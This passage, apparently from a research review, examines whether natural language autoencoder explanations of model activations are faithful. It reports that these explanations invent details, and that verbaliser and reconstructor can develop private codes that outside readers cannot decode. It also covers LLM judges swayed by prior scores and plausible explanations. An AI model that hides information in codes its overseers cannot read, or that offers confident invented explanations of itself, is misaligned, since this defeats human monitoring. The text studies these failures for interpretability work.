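There were 658 such pairs. Because the two texts in a pair share a question and its two possible answers, the average score is also the judge's average log-odds of being right with the matched explanation. Depending on the model, it rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred training steps. Log-odds of 0.6–1.1 correspond to being 65–75% sure of the right answer, and 1.2–2.4 to being 77–92% sure. So NLAs learn to convey specific information, although they also invent details.

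Lek and colleagues also compared both cases with a judge that had no explanation and had to guess. The improvement from matched explanations grew from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49, while the damage from hard negatives grew from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86. The improvement from a guess to certainty is at most log 2, or 0.69, while the damage has no upper limit. Explanations that made the judge more confident in the right answers would therefore produce the same pattern, so these figures don't show that training mainly made the wrong explanations more misleading.

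### Confabulation and better reconstruction

Lek and colleagues also trained new NLAs with the standard method and evaluated them every 100 steps. They combined the share of unsupported or contradicted claims and the number of writing defects into one index. The index rose as reconstruction improved, with a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Any two quantities that increase steadily during training will correlate, so this does not show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. Unsupported content increased moderately, by at most 11 percentage points.

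This differs from the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, so either result could be specific to its setting. Better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate in either study.

The standard reward also gives no credit for some true information. Lek and colleagues show this with an activation that points right, left, up or down with equal probability. Suppose an explanation correctly describes the direction as horizontal. This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the reconstructor must still commit to one direction. If it picks "right", the squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without the explanation, the same guess has errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the explanation doesn't increase the reward.

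In general, when activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest average error that a reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Right and left average to zero, and so do all four directions together. An explanation that narrows down the possibilities without changing the average gets no credit.

Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation, and asks it to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right, and the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up. Without the explanation, the best estimate is a compromise between the two. With it, the reconstructor can exclude up and move its estimate towards the correct answer. The reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

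R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

Here x is the noisy activation, ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 to 8. In the four-direction example, knowing that the direction is horizontal improves the reward by about log 2, the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

The table compares NLAs trained with the standard reward and with Flow-NLA.

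| Model and training | Questions about the text answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of explanation taken up by such claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
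| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness. It was slightly worse at predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus and slightly better at predicting Gemma's. But most claims were still unsupported, because Flow-NLA mainly kept confabulation from rising above the level it had reached after the warm start.

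It is also unclear why Flow-NLA helped. The four-direction example shows how a reward can miss true information, which is a different problem from failing to penalize false claims, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favour unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differed in other ways, such as scoring explanations with a running average of recent reconstructors, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

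### Changing one claim at a time

The source-support judge measures whether a claim is true of the text. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) instead measured whether the reconstruction depends on the claim. He replaced a single claim in an explanation from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA with a false alternative and ran the reconstructor on both versions of the explanation. If reconstruction quality fell by more than a set threshold, he counted the claim as *grounded*.

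The original explanations gave good reconstructions, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet only 4.2%, 2.1% or 1.6% of the 1,517 specific claims were grounded, depending on the threshold. Reconstruction stayed good after paraphrasing but worsened sharply when Dingeto hid the content words. It seems to depend on the gist of the explanation and very little on any particular fact.

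Dingeto warns that the figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because reconstruction is not very sensitive to individual claims. In a control where a topic was known to be present in the activation, a related test detected it only 28% of the time. The control used a different procedure, so its detection rate can't be used to correct the 2% figure. But even if the audit had missed three quarters of the grounded claims, the true figure at the middle threshold would be only about 8%.

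The figure is low partly because the activation often doesn't contain the details. Simple classifiers that Dingeto trained on the activations themselves recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist. When the details are missing, a verbaliser that has learned to include names and quotations mostly has to guess them.

A claim can also be grounded and false. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories and marketplace descriptions built from templates, so that he knew every fact in them. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false word reliably helped the reconstructor find the right activation. When he switched to a reconstructor that had not trained with that verbaliser, the share of claims in the coded positions that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Like the new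 reconstructor, an outside reader would not have learned the code, but it would take the false word at face value.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, because paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French barely affected the reconstruction. Those tests might miss a code like the one Dingeto found, since translating an explanation into French leaves a wrong name unchanged.

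### Claims that the text cannot settle

If explanations mostly convey gist, the verbaliser might merely restate nearby text and reveal nothing about the model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues tested this in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever using it. They used three versions of each of four base models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They gave all three versions the same prompts, which contained none of the words, and used the base model's verbaliser without further training.

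Where the text was identical across versions, explanations named the version's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. The verbaliser must have obtained the word from the activation, because restating the same text cannot produce three different answers. This doesn't mean that most of its claims come from the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find explanations that quoted the text word for word.

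The result supports the idea that a claim with no basis in the text may still describe the model's computation. For example, the invented reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* could reflect an association that the model made. Zhang and Turner call claims "implausible" instead of "false" because they cannot rule this out.

The defence leaves most of the problem unresolved. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about hidden computation and predictions about later text from their scores, so the 76% to 93% of claims that failed were about the text itself. An explanation that gives a performer the wrong name misinforms the reader about the passage, whatever the model was computing. And if the invented details were usually in the activation, changing them should have affected the reconstruction more often than it did in Dingeto's audit, even given the test's low sensitivity.

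There is no comparable error rate for explicit claims about computation, and the confabulation results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also cover only claims about the text. The researchers confirmed some claims about computation in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers later found training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. Other explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change to the activation, which altered the rhyme about half the time.

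Šekrst and Geld reply that such edits show that a word picks out a state with some influence on the output, but the explanation may still be wrong about what that state does. The same problem arises with claims that a model believes it is being tested. These claims become more common when a prompt looks more like a test, but that would also happen if the activation only registered that the prompt was artificial. Hidden goals and beliefs are among the main things researchers want NLAs to reveal, and claims about them are the hardest to check, because a reader can look for a name in the transcript but cannot determine from the transcript alone whether the model had a particular belief.

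## When the reader sees only the explanation

A reader who has only the explanation must decide which claims to believe without being able to check them, for example by looking up a name in the transcript. Denamganaï tested language models in this position by giving them an NLA explanation of one activation from a conversation, along with several short accounts of the conversation, and asking them to pick the true account.

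### One true account and its rivals

The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. For each conversation, Qwen2.5-7B wrote true accounts of one or two sentences, each covering a single aspect: the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did, or what the assistant did. It then edited each account into up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims to something absent from the conversation. For example, it changed an account of a user creating a "reality-shifting adventure" to describe a "time-traveling adventure" instead.

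Denamganaï calls a true account and its rivals a *lineup*. A rival was included only if it was fluent and Qwen, given the transcript, picked the true account over it whichever of the two came first. Checking both orders mattered because Qwen tended to pick the first account. Given two true accounts, it picked the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

The reader was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was less likely to favour Qwen's writing because it comes from a different model family. It picked one account from each lineup. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. Suppose the true account is the reality-shifting one and it has eight rivals. If the reader picks it, it beats all eight and scores 1. If the reader picks the time-travel account instead, the true account loses to that rival and ties with the other seven, so it scores 3.5/8, or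 0.44. Random guessing averages 0.5.

A score above 0.5 doesn't show that the explanation helped, because editing can leave traces. The time-travel rival also had "crafting" where the true account had "creating", and a reader might guess that the plainer sentence is the original. Denamganaï therefore ran the same lineups with explanations from other conversations. The score that the reader gets this way is the *shuffled-evidence floor*, and the *gain* is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

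gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

With explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the average score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563. The gain was therefore 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. In a full lineup of nine accounts, a reader with these scores would name the true account about 32% of the time with the right explanation and 22% with the wrong one. Even this may overstate how much the right explanation helps, since the wrong one describes another conversation and could push the reader towards a rival account instead of leaving it neutral.

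### The right conversation but the wrong details

Denamganaï explained activations from two models, Qwen2.5-7B on 96 conversations and Gemma-3-12B on 93. In an easier set of lineups, true accounts of other conversations replaced the edited rivals, so the reader only had to identify the conversation the explanation was about.

The reader also worked with two other explainers, an activation oracle and the *logit lens*. The activation oracle exists for Gemma but not for this Qwen model. The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would then be most likely to produce next.

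| What the reader received | Gain in finding the right conversation | Gain in separating the true account from edited rivals |
|---|---|---|
| NLA explanation, Qwen | 73% | 12% |
| NLA explanation, Gemma | 77% | 26% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma, same layer as the NLA | 60% | 19% |
| Activation oracle, Gemma, its default layer | 47% | 8% |
| Logit lens, Qwen | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens, Gemma | 21% | 7% |
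| Transcript, Qwen's conversations | 95% | 99.7% |

NLA explanations usually let the reader find the conversation, but they helped much less with its details. The small gains against edited rivals seem to come from the content of the explanations. When Denamganaï reworded the true account to share less phrasing with its rivals, the gains stayed at about 12% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma, while the gain from the transcript fell to 92%.

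The near-perfect result with the transcript is partly due to how the lineups were made, because a model with the transcript had already filtered the rivals. But the lineups were not hard for a reader with the evidence. A small model that only judges whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript. For Qwen, its 7% gain from the NLA explanations was not statistically significant.

The comparison is also uneven because the transcript covers the whole conversation, while the explanation covers one activation near its end. Denamganaï trained a linear probe to predict a numerical summary of the transcript from that activation. The probe's prediction gained 17%, or 5% after rewording, whereas the true summary would have gained 81% and 60%, respectively. Much of the detail may therefore be missing from the activation, or present in a form that a simple probe cannot extract. In practice,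 people usually read NLA explanations at many positions, which might recover more of the detail.

Private codes between the verbaliser and the reconstructor don't seem to be the main problem. Denamganaï tested this by using a reconstructor as the reader. It turned the explanation and each account into vectors, then picked the account whose vector was closest to the explanation's. On Qwen's explanations, Qwen's own reconstructor gained 18%, and so did Gemma's, which had never trained with Qwen's verbaliser. On Gemma's explanations, Gemma's own reconstructor had a 12-percentage-point advantage, but it disappeared when the true account was in different words.

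The other explainers could probably do better than they did here. The oracle was trained to answer specific questions, but it received only the request "Describe this text." and did not receive the candidate accounts. The reader got the logit lens output as a bare list of 30 tokens from one layer.

The oracle and the NLA also gave such different accounts of the same Gemma activations that a reader with only one would not know what the other contained. An LLM judge found 71% of the ideas in the oracle's answers unsupported by the NLA's explanations, and 84% of the ideas in the NLA's explanations unsupported by the oracle's answers. In the first few conversations that Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the content of the conversation, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply.

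### What a reconstruction score cannot certify

Developers judge an NLA mainly by how well its reconstructor rebuilds activations. Denamganaï proves that no such score, however high, guarantees that a reader will learn anything true from the explanation. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "Python" and "JavaScript" everywhere, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a reader would mistake each language for the other.

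The proof generalises this to any consistent relabelling σ of the possible texts. If AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The relabelling cancels out in the combined result, so it does not change the reconstruction score, which depends only on that result. But a reader that gives the words different meanings than the NLA does may recover something different from the explanation.

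A wholesale swap of meanings is possible, but training is unlikely to produce one, because the warm start teaches the verbaliser ordinary English and a penalty keeps it close to that style. Among NLAs that people actually train, those that reconstruct better could still give more useful explanations. But the NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that started from false statements reconstructed well while making almost no plausible claims.

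Denamganaï's other formal result is the limit described in the first section. If the transcript determines a fact, an explanation cannot contain more information about that fact than the transcript does. The lineups test only such facts, so they could not have shown an advantage over a capable reader with the transcript, however good the NLA was.

Denamganaï argues that the poor results are still worrying. Facts in the transcript are the easy case, so if an NLA gets them wrong, there is no reason to trust it on claims that nobody can check. This is a reasonable point about the burden of proof, but an NLA could be poor at describing the conversation's details and better at describing the model's plans. An activation near the end of a conversation may contain little about what the user asked for and a lot about what the model will do next.

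### A fact that the transcript does not settle

The hint experiment from the first section directly tests a fact about the model's processing. For each answer, the reader had to decide whether the hint had caused it or had only matched an answer the model reached on its own.

A reader who knew the answers to the questions could do well on this task without any information about the model. Hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was right more than half the time. Predicting that the hint changed the answer whenever the hint is wrong gives an AUC of 0.82 on one benchmark. Denamganaï therefore also scored the cases with wrong hints separately and gave both kinds of case equal weight, so that this shortcut no longer helps.

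On these cases, the LLM reader's gain was −0.3% from the explanations and 17% from the transcript, though the transcript stopped just before the answer. The reader may have judged from the question and the hint how likely the model was to give in. This worked less well for Gemma, where the gain from the transcript was only 4%.

The linear probe's success does not seem to come from the same shortcut. On the first benchmark, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.84 on questions that the model got wrong without a hint, where knowing the right answers could not help, although there were only 14. The comparison favours the probe, because it trained on labelled examples of exactly this distinction and Denamganaï chose the best of nine positions for it. Still, the explanations at that position gave the reader a gain of about zero in identifying even the type of hint in the prompt, compared with 99% from the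 transcript.

Denamganaï also checked other positions on a small set of prompts. At one of them, the end of the hint, the explanations did mention the hint, but they did so whether or not it went on to change the answer. The probe was also close to chance there. So the explanations mentioned the hint where the activation held little information about its effect, but not where it held more. The oracle and the logit lens did no better as explainers. Neither gave a gain above 5%, and the oracle's descriptions made the reader slightly worse than its floor.

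In a similar audit, the explanations did reveal the influence, but not whether it had changed the model's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked a Qwen and a Gemma model opinion questions from international surveys, with and without pressure towards one option. The pressure might be a stated preference from the user or a claim that most people chose that option. Sood then applied a simple classifier to the words of the NLA explanations. It identified the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98 and, where there was enough data, the direction of the pressure with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92. Its AUC was only 0.58 to 0.60 for whether the pressure had changed the answer.

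Even that small signal may add nothing beyond the model's answer, which alone predicted the change about as well. A probe on the same activations did better, with 0.86 for the claim about other people's choices and 0.68 for the stated preference. The result depends on the data. The classifier reached 0.83 to 0.92 on another set of questions, but Sood considers that set an easier test because it had only 32 distinct claims and the pressure worked much more often.

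Sood also added a sentence to each explanation saying whether the pressure had changed the answer. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training probably did little to reward the verbaliser for including this information. Karvonen and colleagues found the same omission when they gave interpretability tools to readers that also had the transcript. The tools' outputs usually described both a feature of the prompt and the model's behaviour, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour.

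Despite these failures, explanations can reveal things that aren't in the transcript. In the experiments with secret words, NLAs named words that appeared nowhere in the text. NLAs convey themes best, and a secret word is a theme that can run through an activation. But a description of themes can easily leave out whether a hint changed an answer, because that depends on what would have happened without the hint.

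### Good prose without better decisions

Explanations of feature attributions can also be easy to read but not very useful. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicted a French household's weekly electricity consumption. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the model's SHAP scores into short prose explanations. In an earlier study of the same method, an automated grader rated these two models' explanations an average of 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence.

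The readers were also GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for people without technical training. Besides the explanation, they always saw the prediction and the input data, and usually the SHAP scores. They did not see the week's actual consumption, which would have shown whether the prediction was right. The study covered 60 weeks and 2,730 judgements in five experiments.

| Task | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
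|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the prediction's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in an experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the output changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after five worked examples, with explanations only in the examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a prediction based on corrupted data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

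None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but the margins of error were wide enough to allow a useful benefit from explanations. Accuracy with explanations also differed by almost 9 points between the first two rows, even though they cover the same task with the same information.

Estimating the error was probably a poor test. The error was between 5% and 15% in 29 of the 60 weeks, so a reader that always gave this answer would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the actual readers in either experiment. If the size of the error is hard to predict from the available information, even an excellent explanation can't help much.

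The result for corrupted data is clearer. Lukassen and colleagues changed the figures for earlier weeks so that consumption was too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, then reran the prediction and the SHAP scores. The explanations described the new scores accurately but made them sound sensible, and the readers flagged half as many of the bad predictions. They also accepted slightly more of the good predictions, 98.3% compared with 95.0%.

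Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced the readers' ability to flag unreliable predictions, but the figures fit a general shift towards trust at least as well. The readers' d′, the standard signal detection measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, is about 1.1 both with and without explanations. They seem to have become more willing to call any prediction reliable, which was harmful because they already missed most of the unreliable ones.

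The placebo was an explanation of a different week. Readers were right 45.8% of the time with it, about as often as with the real explanation or none. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation. The increase with the real explanation was statistically significant. The increase with the placebo narrowly missed significance, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Any fluent text on the subject may therefore raise confidence a little, even when the reader has the data to see that the text doesn't match it.

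Readable text lets a reader use what an explanation states outright. When Denamganaï added the made-up word "zorblax" to both the explanation and the true account, the reader's score rose to 0.976. Sood's LLM judge also did well when a sentence in the explanation named the influence, and worse when it had to infer the influence from other clues. But a reader can use a false statement just as easily. NLA explanations state invented names as confidently as correct themes, so a reader that has only the explanation cannot tell from the writing which details are invented.

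## When the reader has both the evidence and an earlier judgement

A reader that also has the evidence can check doubtful claims, so if it still answers wrongly, the cause is not missing information. The simplest test gives the reader the item to judge and an earlier verdict, such as a score or label, without any reasons. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran this test on eight language models.

### A random score next to the answer

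The judges scored 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 had written them to be "competent but not exceptional", and the researchers replaced any that turned out excellent or poor. A score of at least 4 out of 5 counted as acceptance. Each judge saw every text with three different prompts:

- The *baseline prompt* contained the task, the text and the scoring guide.
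- The *revision prompt* also mentioned that the text was a revision.
- The *prior-score prompt* mentioned the revision too, and added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior score below 4.

Kapetanovic and colleagues repeated each combination 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the output is). Of the resulting 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prior-score prompt with the baseline.

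| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
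| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though the drop was tiny for two of them. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Among the three Llama models, the smallest reacted most and the middle one least. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may react differently.

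A small drop in the average score can cause many more rejections when many scores lie close to the pass mark. Gemma's average fell by only 0.07, but it accepted 5.7 percentage points fewer texts, a larger drop in acceptance than Llama-3.2-3B's. The average drop in score was 0.05 for code review and about 0.3 for the other three categories, but each category had only five texts, so this difference could be due to the particular texts.

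The texts were fairly good, but the limited room for scores to rise does not seem to explain why they fell. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of judge and text with a baseline score between 3.0 and 4.5, and found an average drop of 0.23, about the same as overall.

### The value of the score or its presence

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, people who saw a higher number gave higher estimates. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 for the same pattern by giving it one of the creative texts with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The average score was 5.00 with the baseline prompt, 4.80 with the revision prompt and 4.36 with a prior score. The probability that GPT-4.1 began its score with a 4 rather than a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%. The value of the prior score made practically no difference.

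If GPT-4.1 had treated the prior score as evidence, it should have reacted more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9. It may instead have treated any prior score as a sign that the text had already failed once.

This pattern is not general. The researchers chose this text because the effect on it was strong. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and the two larger Llama models hardly reacted. On one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score did depend on the value of the prior score, which looks like ordinary anchoring. GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each additional point of prior score. If the relationship was roughly linear, a prior score of 1.0 lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 0.8, while 3.9 barely lowered it.

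It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the prior score. The prior-score prompt differed from the revision prompt in layout and attempt number, and "attempt 4" may suggest that something was wrong with the first three. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that separating these causes would require a prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number. They also used no prior scores above the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise a judge's rating.

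Judges' scores also change for trivial reasons. Li, Dou and colleagues (*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) added a reference answer marked with the top score to the prompts of five judges, and 35% to 49% of the scores changed. But just writing the scale in Roman numerals changed 16% to 34% of the scores on the same data. A reference answer also shows the judge what a good answer looks like, so some of the changes it caused may have been improvements. Kapetanovic and colleagues mostly avoid both problems because they compared averages over many calls and used random prior scores.

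### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 messages from a company's compliance system. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier based on Llama-3-8B had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 labelled the messages again, with and without an earlier label in the prompt. The earlier label was always wrong. For messages the classifier had mislabelled, the earlier label was the classifier's own. For the others, the researchers picked a wrong label at random.

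| Messages | Prompt | GPT-4.1 correct | GPT-4.1 chose the wrong earlier label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 that the classifier got wrong | Baseline | 21.62% | 65.77% |
| | Revision remark only | 22.97% | 65.77% |
| | With the earlier label | 11.26% | 81.53% |
| 219 that the classifier got right | Baseline | 76.26% | 11.42% |
| | With the earlier label | 68.49% | 18.72% |

The earlier label roughly halved the number of mistakes that GPT-4.1 corrected. It also caused GPT-4.1 to switch to the wrong label given in the prompt for 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages in the second group that the model labelled correctly on its own.

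GPT-4.1 also made two thirds of the classifier's mistakes without having seen them. These shared mistakes, of the kind discussed earlier, make the 82% agreement look much more like anchoring than it is. Seeing the label added about 16 percentage points to the agreement.

It is less clear that GPT-4.1 should have ignored the classifier. Without an earlier label, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 messages, and the classifier was right on 219. They disagreed on 128 messages, where GPT-4.1 was right 48 times, the classifier was right 52 times and neither was right 28 times. Switching to the classifier's real label in every disagreement would therefore have done no harm on average. GPT-4.1 never saw a correct label, so the experiment could detect harmful flips but not helpful ones. It shows that a label influences GPT-4.1, but not that GPT-4.1 would rely too much on the labels it would see in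 practice.

### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two instructions to reduce the earlier verdict's influence on GPT-4.1 as a judge. In one, they required it to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving its verdict. In the other, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. The scores in the table come from a single summary, and the accuracies come from the 219 messages that the classifier got right.

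| Prompt | Score without and with a prior score | Accuracy without and with a wrong label | Right answers that became the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 → 3.82 | 76.3% → 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4.46 → 3.83 | 68.0% → 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 4.50 → 4.04 | 74.4% → 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the model to disregard the prior score reduced the drop in scores. With step-by-step reasoning, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63, and GPT-4.1 became about twice as sensitive to the value of the prior score. With the warning, the value no longer had an influence, but the presence of a prior score still lowered scores by almost half a point. The warning also raised the score when no prior score was present, so it is hard to tell how it affected the model's judgement.

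The warning worked better on the labels. With the warning, there was no measurable loss of accuracy, although a change of about 5 percentage points in either direction is still possible. Step-by-step reasoning was not clearly better or worse than the standard prompt at limiting the loss of accuracy.

Both instructions also helped GPT-4.1 correct the classifier's mistakes. With the earlier label in the prompt, it corrected 22.5% of them under either instruction, compared with 11.3% under the standard prompt. Without the label, it corrected 36.9% with step-by-step reasoning and 29.7% with the warning. The instructions improved its judgement in general, but it still corrected fewer mistakes when it saw the label.

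*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar result for 38 models on a graduate economics exam. An irrelevant passage in a problem lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy from 49% to 56% on problems without the passage, but did not narrow the gap between problems with and without it.

What the judge writes down first may matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked judges to compare two summaries, with labels that gave the true source of each, swapped the sources or added a meaningless badge. In one procedure, the judge reasoned through a list of criteria before deciding. In another, it first took notes with quotations from the original document, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without revising the notes. The second procedure made judges much less sensitive to the labels.

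### Explanations for and against the right answer

An explanation that gives reasons could be safer than a bare label, because the reader can check the reasons and reject bad ones. It could also be more dangerous, because bad reasons may be convincing. Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations explained*, tested explanations on both sides of a question.

Three small models, from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, served as both explainers and readers. Each explainer received a pair of texts and the correct relation between them, such as contradiction. It then wrote one explanation of why the relation holds and another of when it might not. The readers saw the same texts with one of these explanations, with a human explanation of the right answer, or with no explanation. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three readers, with ranges across the three explainers.

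| Task | No explanation | Human explanation | Supporting explanation | Contradicting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, English (e-SNLI) | 50% | 61% | 64–95% | 42–60% |
| Yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 57% | 64% | 65–85% | 49–54% |
| Cause and effect (e-CARE) | 50% | 59% | 68–89% | 51–61% |
| Entailment, Italian (e-RTE-3-it) | 47% | 50% | 58–67% | 20–34% |

Supporting explanations always raised average accuracy. Contradicting ones usually lowered it, and on the Italian texts two of the three explainers brought the readers' accuracy below the 33% expected from guessing. The main exceptions came from DeepSeek, whose contradicting explanations raised accuracy on two tasks. Zaninello and colleagues found that, in a sample of contradicting explanations that had led to right answers, the explainer either declined to argue for the wrong answer or reasoned at such length that the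 text ended before reaching it.

The gains from supporting explanations don't show that explanations improve reasoning, because the explainers knew the answers. The researchers replaced words such as "contradiction" with a placeholder, but the reader can still tell that two sentences conflict from an explanation of why they do. Human explanations may have helped less because they revealed less about the answer. The prompt also called the explanation a hint and asked the reader to use it.

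The study is more useful as a measure of how far readers follow an explanation, whether it is right or wrong. The break-even formula from Kawada and Kellis gives a rough estimate of how accurate an explainer must be to help. On the Italian texts, readers scored 47% without an explanation, 66% when Llama's explanation supported the right answer and 34% when it contradicted that answer. By the formula, Llama's explanations would help if they supported the right answer more than 41% of the time, and Gemma's if they did so more than 63% of the time.

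### When the explainer can be wrong

In practice an explainer is not given the right answer, and it can write an equally fluent explanation for a wrong one. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, studied this with 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly, and wrote an explanation for each answer. Fourteen judges then assessed the answers, always with the image and sometimes with the explanation too.

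The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average without explanations, but only 29.7% when given a short justification of the answer. Their rejection rate for right answers fell by nearly as much, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The judges became more willing to accept any answer, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) did not clearly change. Because they also accepted more right answers, their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the change.

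Even when a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation. With generic filler in place of the explanation, this happened only 10% of the time, so extra text alone does not account for the effect.

Explanations taken from other questions made all 14 judges more likely to reject answers. The judges could therefore detect when an explanation didn't fit the question, but they seem to have been much worse at detecting when one didn't fit the image. Arguments built on 41 persuasive techniques, including threats, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by an average of 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the plain justification did.

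Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but on a separate set of questions the explanations misled it as they did the others. The eight open models showed the largest effect, a drop of about 20 percentage points.

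### A model's explanation of its own answer

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave judges a different task. A judge saw a yes/no question, a model's answer to it and a related follow-up question. It then predicted how the model would answer the follow-up, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The original answer acts as an anchor because a judge can repeat it as its prediction.

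GPT-4's explanations reduced this repetition in 53 of the 56 comparisons Hong and Roth report. The comparisons cover two judges, two kinds of explanation and seven ways of writing the follow-up question, with separate figures for cases where the original answer was wrong. Repetition mostly fell further in those cases, by as much as 30 percentage points.

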